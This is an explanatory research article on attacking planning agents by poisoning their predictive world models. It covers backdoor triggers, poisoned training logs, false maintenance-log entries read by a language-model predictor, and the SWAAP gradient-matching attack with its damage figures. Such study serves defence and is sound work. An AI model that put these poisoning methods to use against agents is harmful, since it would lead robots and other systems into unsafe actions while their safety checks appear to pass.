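# Poisoning the predictive models that planning agents use to foresee consequences

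## Predictive models in planning agents and the ways to attack them

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting what each would lead to. Robot arms, self-driving cars and programs that operate websites can all work this way. The agent's predictor takes a situation and a proposed action and forecasts the result. It may be a hand-built simulator, a neural network trained on recorded experience, or a language model that predicts what would happen next. An attacker who corrupts the forecasts can make a chosen action look best, so that the agent picks it even though its goal, instructions and planning procedure are unchanged.

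Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1970s, but research on attacks against learned ones is recent. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe their attack as the first to corrupt the predictions of a deep neural model of this kind through its training data. Interest in such attacks has arisen because developers have begun to download predictive models ready-made, as they already do with language models, rather than bear the expense of training good ones. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, expect this practice to become more common as the models grow.

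### States, actions and dynamics

A hospital cart that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward can go down a short ramp or along a longer, level corridor. The cart's state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including its position, its speed and whether the floor is wet. An action is a command to its motors. The reward is a number that scores each step, with points for a delivery and a deduction for broken bottles. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state for every state and action. For example, the cart stops within half a metre when it brakes on dry linoleum but slides into the wall when it brakes on the wet ramp.

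This set-up is a Markov decision process. The agent aims to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A world model is a network that estimates the cart's dynamics from records of the form (s, a, s′): a state, an action, and the state that followed. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, training minimises the sum of ‖s′ − P(s, a)‖² over all records, where P(s, a) is the model's prediction. The difference between the recorded next state and the predicted one is called the residual. Training shrinks the residuals whether a record is true or forged, which makes the model vulnerable to poisoning.

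A real cart has a camera rather than direct access to its state, so a modern world model begins with an encoder. In LeWorldModel, a small world model with 15 million parameters by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (*LeWorldModel*, 2026), the encoder compresses an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers, the latent state z. A second network, the latent dynamics, takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state, z′ = f(z, a). Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back in with the next action produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states as long as the planner needs.

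Many world models have a third part, a reward predictor, which estimates the reward for a latent state and an action. LeWorldModel has no reward predictor, so the user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and a rollout scores well if its last latent state is close to the encoding of that image.

Everything after the encoder works on those 192 numbers. If the encoder maps a wet ramp and a dry ramp to the same point, no later component can tell them apart.

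### Searching over rollouts

Model predictive control, a method from industrial process engineering, plans a short stretch ahead, acts, observes the result and plans again. There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so the planner samples some, commonly with the cross-entropy method. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach with a world model of the same name, whose encoder is a ready-made image network left unchanged.

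1. Encode the current camera image and the picture of the goal.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. Run every sequence through the world model and score the rollout by how near its last latent state comes to the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, the "elites", and move the distribution to match their mean and spread.
5. Draw a new batch from the updated distribution, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
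6. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, or the first few, then take a new image and start over.

For the cart, the first batch would contain plans that go down the ramp, plans that follow the corridor, and many that run into furniture. After a few rounds, the plans that hit furniture would be gone, and nearly all the rest would follow whichever route the model scores best.

The planner relies heavily on the model between observations. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round and keep 30. On Push-T, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, they allow up to 30 rounds with five-step rollouts, so the model predicts up to 45,000 transitions between observations. Each step represents five motor commands, and the agent executes all 25 before it plans again.

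TD-MPC2, an agent that Hansen, Su and Wang (*TD-MPC2*, 2023) tested on 104 control tasks, observes its environment more often because it executes only the first action of each plan. It searches with a method closely related to the cross-entropy method. It scores each rollout by adding the discounted sum of the rewards from its reward predictor to a learned estimate of all the reward that would follow the last predicted step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind for continuous control.

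An agent can correct ordinary prediction errors by observing its surroundings often and replanning. Zhou and colleagues compared an agent that executed a single plan without new observations with one that replanned along the way. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in a maze and from 74% to 96% in a task with two rooms and a door. A corrupted model is harder to correct for, because the agent uses the same model to make every new plan.

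### Training in imagination

Search can be slow. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for one plan on a single graphics card, though LeWorldModel reduces this to less than a second. The other main way to use a world model moves the computation into training.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the standard example. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. The agent has three networks: the world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future rewards from a given state.

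Training in imagination starts from states the agent has actually visited. The actor chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. This repeats for 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. Training then shifts the actor's parameters towards actions whose imagined outcomes scored higher. Meanwhile, the agent keeps collecting experience in the real environment, and the world model trains on it.

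DreamerV3 does no lookahead when deployed. Its actor takes the latent state and outputs an action directly. A false prediction during training therefore becomes part of the actor's learned behavior, and repairing the world model later does not correct that behavior until someone retrains the actor. The encoder is still needed after training because the actor's input is the latent state, not the image.

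Cosmos-Predict, NVIDIA's line of video generators, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. The models continue a scene from text, an image or a video, and in one variant from a robot's actions. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) introduced version 2.5, in sizes of 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, as a source of synthetic training data and a place to test robot policies, because training in the real world is "often slow, costly, and risky". The current family is Cosmos 3, released on 31 May 2026, but according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the older models remain available.

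A system can also use its predictor for a predictive safety check, in which it forecasts an action's consequences before executing it and blocks the action if they look harmful. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong forecast that makes a dangerous action look certified as safe.

### One crash, four attacks

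Suppose someone wants the cart to take the wet ramp and crash.

An attack on the policy changes the rule that turns states into actions, so that at the junction the actor outputs "left", towards the ramp, whatever the forecast. An attack on the reward changes the score. If broken bottles no longer lower it, the planner takes the ramp even though the rollout includes the crash. If the cart accepts instructions in words, an attack on the prompt consists of a forged order to use the ramp. In all these cases the predictions stay correct, and anyone who inspected them would see the crash.

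An attack on the predictor leaves the planner's code, scoring function and instructions unchanged. The poisoned model predicts that the cart will stop within half a metre on the wet ramp. Rollouts down the ramp therefore end in an early delivery with every bottle intact, so the planner ranks them first and sends the cart down. An inspector who checks the goal, the instructions and the planner's code finds nothing wrong, and the forecasts also look safe.

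Attackers can use text to target an agent's predictor as well as its prompt. If a cart's predictor is a language model that consults a maintenance log, a false entry about a new non-slip coating on a ramp changes the model's prediction of what will happen there, even though the entry contains no instructions.

The predictive model, reward predictor and policy are not always separate in software. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 package the reward predictor with the world model, so whoever controls the file could alter both. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes models that predict future video and generate robot actions within one network, so the predictor and policy share the same weights. The experiments separate these parts more clearly than practical systems might. Hu and colleagues falsify only the recorded next states and leave the states, actions and rewards unchanged. In the DreamerV3 experiments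 of Riaño and colleagues, the victim discards the supplied reward predictor and trains a new one, together with a new actor and critic, and the attack still succeeds.

### Poisoning, backdoors and test-time manipulation

Attacks on a predictor differ in when they happen. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulating training data so that standard learning procedures optimise the adversary's objective.

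Some authorities define poisoning more broadly. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also includes crafted data that reaches a model at the time of use. By that definition, a false entry in the cart's maintenance log would also be poisoning. The narrow sense seems more useful for planning agents because the remedies differ. A developer can delete a false log entry, but deleting false training records does not repair a model that has already learned from them.

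A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker wants the compromised model f\* to behave like the clean model f on ordinary inputs, so that f\*(x) ≈ f(x). When the input carries the trigger, written T(x), the attacker wants a chosen result y\*, so that f\*(T(x)) = y\*. The first condition preserves clean performance, which is how well the system does its ordinary task without the trigger, and lets the model pass inspection.

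In an image classifier, y\* is a wrong label. A world model is harder to attack, as Riaño and colleagues point out, because it outputs predictions that an actor or planner outside the attacker's control turns into an action. The attacker therefore has to alter the predictions so that the victim's own optimisation selects the desired action.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) bases its classification on the distinction between where an attacker plants a backdoor and the channel that later triggers it. In the experiments of Huang, Liang and colleagues (*TrojanWorld*, 2026), the trigger is a magenta ball in a simulated scene, which the agent's ordinary camera picks up. The backdoor itself is in the model's weights, so improving the camera would not remove it.

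In test-time manipulation, the attacker feeds a misleading input to an unpoisoned model while the agent runs. *TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) does this with a small patch in the camera image that disturbs the planner's ranking of rollouts. The paper calls its method a backdoor because the patch acts as a trigger. The label is misleading, since the attacker cannot alter the weights, the training data or the environment's dynamics.

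### What the attacker knows and where the attacker stands

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and weights. Duan and colleagues assume this access, as do Hu and colleagues in their main experiments, which they present as a feasibility study and a worst case. A gray-box attacker knows only some of the internals. In the variant Hu and colleagues tried, the attacker knows neither the victim's exact parameters nor the task the agent will perform. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals and prepares the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the victim.

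White-box access is often a realistic assumption for world models, though it would be a generous one for a closed commercial system. Hansen and colleagues published more than 300 checkpoints (files of trained weights) of TD-MPC2, and NVIDIA offers checkpoints of Cosmos 3 for download. How much a malicious supplier knows about the customer's side is more open to dispute. Huang and colleagues let their attacker train against the exact actor or planner that the victim will run. Riaño and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only whether the victim will run an actor or a planner, and who has to build a different attack for each.

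These four teams worked only with TD-MPC2, DreamerV3, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and one relative of DreamerV3, and none of them attacked a model the size of Cosmos. Riaño and colleagues explain their choice by saying that few published world models come with a complete, reproducible control pipeline.

An attacker can reach the predictor from five positions, which require very different access. Some require no insider. For example, NVIDIA took some of the raw video for Cosmos-Predict2.5 from open internet platforms, where outsiders can upload material. One position can also give an attacker access to another. Liu and colleagues warn that a single compromised video generator could produce many false training examples, and that an agent may store the outcome of an attack as legitimate experience and learn from it later.

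| Position | Access the attacker needs | How the forecast goes wrong | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Write access to logged experience before the developer trains or updates the model, for example through a logging path, a data-aggregation service or an insider account | The model learns false consequences from altered records | Hu and colleagues |
| Checkpoint | Control of the model's training before release; afterwards, only a way to show the trigger to the agent | The weights contain a backdoor that distorts predictions when the trigger appears | Riaño and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
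| Simulator | Control of a simulator or video generator that others use for training data, practice or testing | Policies and other models learn from false outcomes | Liu and colleagues |
| Live observations | A way to alter the scene or the camera image while the agent runs; Duan and colleagues also assume knowledge of the weights | A sound model starts its rollouts from a false picture of the present | Duan and colleagues |
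| Retrieved text | The ability to add or edit a document, log or web page that the agent will look up | A language model forecasts from false facts | Liu and colleagues |

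## How a small change in the model changes the plan

Suppose the hospital cart earns 9 points for every trip along the corridor, where it never crashes. A trip down the wet ramp is faster, so it earns 12 points if the cart doesn't crash, but the cart loses 20 if it does. If p is the chance of a crash, the ramp earns 12(1 − p) − 20p, or 12 − 32p, points on average. The true chance is 30%, so the ramp averages only 2.4 points and the cart should take the corridor.

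An attacker now alters the cart's world model so that it predicts a 5% chance of a crash. The ramp's predicted value rises to 10.4, and the planner chooses it. The cart then earns an average of 2.4 per trip instead of 9. A smaller change would have been enough, because the planner switches to the ramp once the predicted chance of a crash drops below 3/32, about 9.4%.

The altered model looks almost perfect when judged by its average error. Suppose the model is a table with 1,000 entries, one for each state-action pair, and only the altered entry is wrong. That entry understates the chance of a crash by 25 percentage points and overstates the chance of a clean run by the same amount, so its absolute errors add up to 0.5. The average error over the whole table is then 0.0005.

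Suppose an unpoisoned model has every entry off by one percentage point in each direction. Its average error is 0.02, forty times that of the poisoned model. The planner using it still makes the right choice, because it values the ramp at 2.72 at most and the corridor at 8.71 at least. The average weights all 1,000 entries equally, but the cart's decision depends on only two of them.

### How errors add up over a rollout

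Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. For the false ramp entry, it is 0.25.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within e of the true one in total variation. The following argument bounds the error in the model's probability that some event, such as a crash, happens within H steps.

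1. Start a real run and an imagined run in the same state, with the same rule for choosing actions. The two next-state distributions share at least 1 − e of their probability, so one can pair the random draws in such a way that both runs reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e.
2. While the runs have not separated, they face the same situation at the next step, and they again stay together with probability at least 1 − e.
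3. The runs are therefore identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
4. If they are identical, the event has happened in both or in neither. Only separated runs can make the two probabilities differ, so the difference is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H, which is never more than H × e.

With e = 0.01, the predicted chance of a crash within five steps can be wrong by about 5 percentage points. Over 50 steps, the simple product gives a maximum error of 50 points, and the exact expression gives 39.5. Over 200 steps, the product exceeds 100% and is uninformative, while the exact expression gives 87 points. A safety check that compares a predicted chance of harm with a threshold is subject to the same error.

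The same reasoning limits the error in the predicted return, a result known as the simulation lemma. After t steps, the real and imagined state distributions differ by at most t × e. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most t × e too. Adding up these limits gives e × H(H − 1)/2 over H steps, or γe/(1 − γ)² for an endless task with discount factor γ.

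Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how often an agent must try each action before its statistics are reliable. In their version, an environment has N states and the largest possible return over T steps is G. To predict any policy's T-step return to within τ, it is enough to know every reward and transition probability to an accuracy of the order of (τ/(N·T·G))². They considered random sampling errors, which shrink as the agent collects more data.

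Errors in the dynamics can do more damage than errors in the reward. If each predicted reward is off by at most some amount, the return is off by at most that amount times the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound for dynamics errors grows with the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a dynamics error of 0.01, the return could be off by as much as 99 under this bound, in a task where the highest possible return is 100.

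That figure is too high, because adding up the errors step by step eventually counts more misplaced probability than exists. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) instead tracked the overlap between the two distributions, as in the argument above. When the rewards are correct, their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)), which comes to 49.7 in this example. No tighter bound is possible, because they constructed two environments that reach it exactly. In one, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, the agent leaves that state with probability e at each step and earns nothing afterward.

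In all these results, e is the largest error over all states and actions, which is 0.25 for the cart's altered table. Rewards on the ramp range from −20 to 12, a span of 32 points, and 32 × 0.25 = 8, exactly the gap between the predicted 10.4 and the true 2.4. Using the table's average error of 0.00025 instead would give an estimated gap of 0.008.

An average error can be valid if it covers the right states. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. A cart whose plan includes the ramp uses the false entry on every trip, so that entry contributes heavily to the average no matter how large the rest of the table is.

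Errors also accumulate in models that nobody has attacked. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a driving agent and a simple classifier that detects obstacles from the agent's latent state. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random state with an obstacle above a random state without one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 for latent states encoded from real observations and fell to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. Without access to the obstacles' true coordinates, the agent avoided none of them.

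### Why search finds the errors

A plan may have the best forecast because it is good or because the model overrates it. Even if the model's errors average out to zero over all plans, its forecast for the plan that looks best is too high on average. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, calculated how much planners such as DINO-WM underestimate the cost of the plan they choose. They treat a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If N plans have about the same real cost and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen plan's predicted cost is too low by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000.

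They then tested two world models on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner's cost is the distance to a goal image. This cost separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when calculated on the image the robot actually reached, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, when calculated on the model's prediction of that image. With DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 of 112 tasks, and its real cost was higher than predicted in every one of them, typically by a factor of 2.3.

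A search four times as large did not reliably help. It found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. The other model's rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The models were more accurate on Push-T, where the planner usually failed because it had never tried a good plan. The larger search raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. When Jia and colleagues degraded the same model by storing its predictor at 4-bit precision, the share of failures caused by misjudged plans rose from 22% to 91%. More search therefore helps when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans. An attacker who poisons an entry creates a large error on purpose, and a planner that searches more is more likely to come across it.

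Training in imagination carries the same risk. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) warned that a learning agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that optimisation can pull the planner towards action sequences absent from the training data, since nothing in the usual cost function keeps it close to that data.

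The size of the model's errors limits the damage. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans considered. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus g. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g. The cart's model is wrong by 8 about the ramp, so the loss could be as high as 16, but it is actually 6.6.

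The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If the model predicted a 60% chance of a crash on the ramp, it would be badly wrong, but the cart would still take the corridor. Underrating the best plan can also cause harm. You et al. go slightly too far in concluding that only overrated plans do, because their own inequality has a second term for underrating the best plan. An attacker could leave the ramp's forecast alone and make the model predict a 23% chance of a crash in the corridor, which would lower the corridor's value to 2.3. In a building with many good routes, however, the attacker would have to make all of them look worse than the ramp, whereas overrating the ramp takes a single false entry.

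### Accurate predictions and poor plans

Before anyone attacked world models, researchers knew that good prediction does not guarantee good control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem, which arises because models are trained to match recorded data but used to produce good actions. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the proposed remedies by category.

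A model's prediction loss can be a poor guide to how well an agent plans with it. In recent experiments, You and colleagues trained three models on Push-T that differed only in their random starting point. Their prediction losses on held-out data ranged from 0.0089 to 0.0103, but the agents' success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Over all the runs in the study, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024, practically zero. A different score, which measured how well rollouts matched reality in the states that the planner's candidate plans reached, had a correlation of 0.62 with success. The evidence is thin because there were only three runs per setting. Choosing models by this score also worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

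Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, but a planner also uses the model to predict the results of actions that appear in neither. A model can have zero error on all the data and still be arbitrarily wrong about such an action. Low held-out loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to plan with, and it is no evidence about a forged entry that the held-out data do not cover.

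An agent can also plan poorly when its model is good. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, another 2026 ICML paper, Vesessook and Yang examined planners in the style of LeWorldModel that replan before finishing each plan. The usual method scores the last state of the full plan, but the agent replans before reaching it. Scoring the last state the agent would reach before replanning restored performance on Push-T and a two-room navigation task.

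On a harder version of the navigation task, with a distant door, the best planner that relied on a latent score succeeded 26.5% of the time. Adding intermediate waypoints and a local controller raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%. The failures came from how the planner used the model, so a developer cannot infer from an agent's failure that someone has tampered with its predictions.

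### Poisoning the rewards

Early theory on how an attacker can make a planning agent adopt a chosen policy dealt with small environments, and it began with false rewards. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a victim that estimates the dynamics and rewards from a fixed set of records, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker can change only the recorded rewards, so the estimated dynamics stay the same.

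The attacker looks for the smallest change in the rewards that makes a target policy the victim's unique best choice. Every target policy is achievable in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof starts by assigning a long-term value of ε to the target action in each state and 0 to every other action, where ε is any positive margin. Whatever the dynamics, rewards of (1 − γ)ε for each target action and −γε for every other action produce exactly these values, and the attacker writes these rewards into the records.

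That attack may be conspicuous, so Ma and colleagues also bounded the size of the smallest successful attack, measured by the largest change to any single reward. Let Δ be the largest amount, including the margin, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state. The smallest attack then has a size between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ, so an attacker can install a nearly optimal target policy with only small changes to the rewards.

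In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal, and the attack diverted it onto a route through low-reward cells. The reward changes had a total size of 2.64 (the square root of the sum of squares), compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In another, a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics, steered a simulated vehicle. The attack sent the vehicle to a different destination by making reward changes with a total size of 0.73 across 400 records, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. The controller can follow only certain linear policies, which limited the attacker's choice of target.

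### Poisoning the dynamics

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, extended the theory to false dynamics. Their attacker knows the true environment completely and replaces the transition probabilities P with P̂ before the victim plans. If π† is the target policy and ρ(π, P̂) is the average reward per step that policy π earns under the poisoned dynamics, the attacker's problem is:

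- minimise ‖P̂ − P‖
- subject to ρ(π†, P̂) ≥ ρ(π, P̂) + ε for every other policy π
- and P̂(s, a, s′) ≥ δ·P(s, a, s′) for all s, a and s′.

The attacker minimises a quantity that combines the absolute changes in transition probability over all state-action pairs. The number δ, between 0 and 1, prevents the attacker from reducing the probability of any possible transition to zero.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with its "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in a single state, even though the total number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions, this means 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. The problem remains hard because changing the dynamics also changes how often each policy visits each state.

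The size of the attacker's change depends on the target policy's shortfall, χ. For a state s and a competing action a, χ is the extra average reward the agent would gain by switching to a in s, plus the margin, all divided by how often the switched policy visits s. If the result is negative, χ is zero. α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. When the size of the attack is measured by the largest change to any one state-action pair, the bounds are as follows.

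| What the attacker changes | Always possible? | Lower bound on cost | Upper bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | (α/2) · max χ | max χ |
| Dynamics | No | (δα/2) · max χ₀ / max \|V\| | 2 · max (χ₀ + ε(1 + D)) / (χ₀ + β), if β ≥ ε(1 + D) for every competing action with χ > 0 |

Here χ₀ is the shortfall without the margin, V is the value of each state under the target policy, and D is the longest expected travel time between two states under that policy. The term β is the advantage that the target action would have if the competing action led straight to the worst state, minus a correction for δ. The maximum in the upper bound for dynamics is over only the competing actions with χ > 0.

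The upper bound comes from an explicit attack that shifts the model's predictions for competing actions towards the worst state and leaves its forecasts for the target policy accurate. In the cart example, the model would forecast the ramp accurately but falsely predict disaster in the corridor.

In the two-route example too, the required change is the shortfall divided by the gap between the outcomes. The ramp falls 6.6 points short of the corridor and its outcomes are 32 points apart, so the attacker must shift the forecast by 6.6/32, or about 21 percentage points, from 30% to 9.4%. A much smaller shift can be enough when a danger is rare but serious. If a crash lost 200 points and had a true chance of 2%, the ramp would be worth 7.8 points, and lowering the forecast to just under 1.4% would make the planner choose the ramp. Telling those two rates apart would take thousands of recorded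 trips.

An attacker who controls the rewards can always lower the score of every competing action until the target wins. By falsifying the dynamics, an attacker can change only how often the agent expects to receive the existing rewards. If all rewards are equal, every policy scores the same under any dynamics, so false dynamics can't make one look better. Similarly, if a run down the ramp without a crash scored only 8 points, even a predicted crash rate of zero would not beat the corridor's 9, and the attacker would have to falsify the corridor's forecast.

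Rakhsha and colleagues illustrated this with a chain of four states in which the agent can move left or right. Moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise lead to a random state, and the target policy is to always move right. Reward attacks worked for every margin up to 1, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Attacks on the dynamics became impossible above a margin of 0.85. They also took longer to compute than reward attacks, with 3.3 seconds compared with 0.011 for four states, and 157 seconds compared with 0.83 for 100 states.

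In a further experiment, the agent learned while it acted, so the attacker had to falsify its feedback step by step. The attacker has to keep tampering forever if the attack changes the results of the target actions. But if it changes only the results of competing actions, the agent soon stops trying them, and the average amount of tampering per step falls towards zero.

In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the same team let the attacker change rewards and dynamics together. They measured the size of an attack as a weighted total, with weight C_r for each unit of reward change and C_p for each unit of probability change. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one achieves the same effect with a smaller total than changing rewards when γ · C_r · (difference in value between the two states) is greater than 2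 · C_p. The 2 is there because moved probability counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. With equal weights and no discounting, one unit of change to the cart's dynamics can change a route's value by 16 points, compared with 1 point for a unit of change to rewards. In the team's simulations, attacks that combined both kinds of change needed a smaller total than attacks that used only one.

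These attackers knew the whole environment and could edit each transition probability separately. A neural world model doesn't store these probabilities separately, so training it on a false record about the ramp may also change its predictions for other slopes and floors. Rakhsha and colleagues left large and continuous environments to future work.

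## Poisoning the experience a world model learns from

An attacker who cannot edit a neural world model's individual forecasts may still be able to edit the records it learns from. Developers create this opportunity when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small amount of new experience from the place where the agent works. If a hospital's carts upload their logs every night for fine-tuning, anyone who can write to the logs can influence the next day's forecasts.

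Hu and colleagues designed their attack, SWAAP, for this situation. The attacker can change only the recorded next state, and only in a limited share of the fine-tuning records, but can also practise on a clean copy of the environment. The attacker aims for a low return rather than a particular crash or destination.

In most of the experiments, the "next state" is a latent state, so the attacker overwrites 512 numbers that the encoder produced. If the log held only camera images, the attacker would also have to construct an image that the encoder turns into the replacement numbers.

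### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let ψ stand for the parameters of the world model P_ψ, and P for the true dynamics. The agent plans with P_ψ and so ends up with the policy θ\*(ψ) that looks best inside the model. J(P, θ) is the return of policy θ in the real environment, and J(P_ψ, θ) is its return in the model's imagination. The attacker chooses the altered dataset D̃ to solve this problem:

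- minimise J(P, θ\*(ψ)) + λ·L(P_ψ, P)
- where ψ is the result of fine-tuning on D̃
- and θ\*(ψ) maximises J(P_ψ, θ)
- and D̃ differs from the true dataset in at most a fixed share of its records.

L is the model's prediction error in the real environment, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping that error small. The problem has two levels because the attacker minimises the real return while the agent maximises the imagined one.

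To evaluate a single set of forgeries, the attacker would have to fine-tune the model on it, let the agent optimise its behaviour against the resulting model, and then measure the return. There are more ways to pick 500 records out of 5,000 than any search could cover, and each chosen record has 512 numbers to set. Using gradients would require differentiating through the entire fine-tuning run and the agent's own optimisation, which takes too much computation for large networks. SWAAP therefore first searches for a harmful model, ignoring how to produce it, and then searches for records that push the victim's model towards it.

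### Finding a harmful model

The attacker needs to know how the imagined return changes when the model's dynamics change. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, answers the corresponding question for changes in the policy. Hu and colleagues derive a counterpart for the dynamics, the transition-gradient theorem:

∇_ψ J(P_ψ, θ) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ (R_t + γV_{t+1}(s_{t+1})) · ∇_ψ log P_ψ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ]

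Here R_t is the reward at step t, V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) is the expected return from the next state onwards, and E is the average over rollouts in the model. The imagined return rises when the model gives more probability to next states that bring high rewards now or later.

We can check the formula on the cart's ramp. A trip has one step, with a reward of −20 after a crash (probability p) and 12 otherwise. The derivative of log p is 1/p, and that of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so the formula gives p × (−20)/p − (1 − p) × 12/(1 − p) = −32. This matches the slope of the ramp's value, 12 − 32p. TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state instead of a distribution, so the experiments use a version of the theorem that tracks how the value changes with the predicted state.

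The attacker uses this gradient to adjust a model and a policy together. The attacker moves the policy towards a low return in the real environment, and changes the model so that this bad policy looks optimal. This raises the bad policy's imagined return and lowers that of the policy the agent would otherwise prefer. The cart's model would overrate the ramp and underrate the corridor. The penalty L keeps the model's predictions close to the truth. For a given bad policy, there may be no small change to the dynamics that makes it look best.

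### Choosing records that teach it

Training on a record moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its prediction error on that record. An attacker who changes the recorded next state changes that direction.

The attacker first uses a reference set of 50,000 transitions to calculate G_target, the direction in which the clean model would have to move to agree with the harmful one. G_real is the average gradient from the fine-tuning records, true and forged together. The attacker adjusts the forged states to minimise 1 − cos(G_real, G_target), which is zero when the two point the same way, so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards the harmful one. This measure compares only direction because the length of a gradient varies with details such as batch size. The technique, called gradient matching, comes from attacks on supervised learning. A second penalty keeps each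 forged state about as far from the true next state as the clean model's own prediction is.

Hu and colleagues forge the records whose true outcomes differ most from the harmful model's predictions. On humanoid-walk, a simulated walking task, this lowered the return from 868 to 775, whereas forging randomly chosen records lowered it only to 822. They also tried copying the harmful model's predictions straight into the log. In a separate test with a looser penalty, this gave a return of 727, compared with 521 for gradient matching. One likely reason is that copying ignores the influence of the 90% of records that remain true. But both figures are averages over only ten episodes, and the returns varied widely.

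### How much damage the attack did

The main experiments used TD-MPC2 models already trained on a million clean transitions. Each victim then fine-tuned its model on 5,000 more transitions, of which the attacker could alter 500. Fine-tuning on clean data did no harm at the chosen settings. The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. "Random target" keeps the gradient matching but aims it at randomly distorted transitions, and "model replaced" installs the harmful model directly, which a data poisoner could not do.

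| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 |
| dog-walk | 798 | 794 | 748 | 523 |
| dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| pen-twirl-hard | 3574 | 3024 | 2771 | 2743 |
| reach-hard | 743 | 664 | 606 | 410 |
| push | 1784 | 1476 | 1641 | 1464 |
| soccer | 1724 | 1711 | 1479 | 1555 |
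| lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 |
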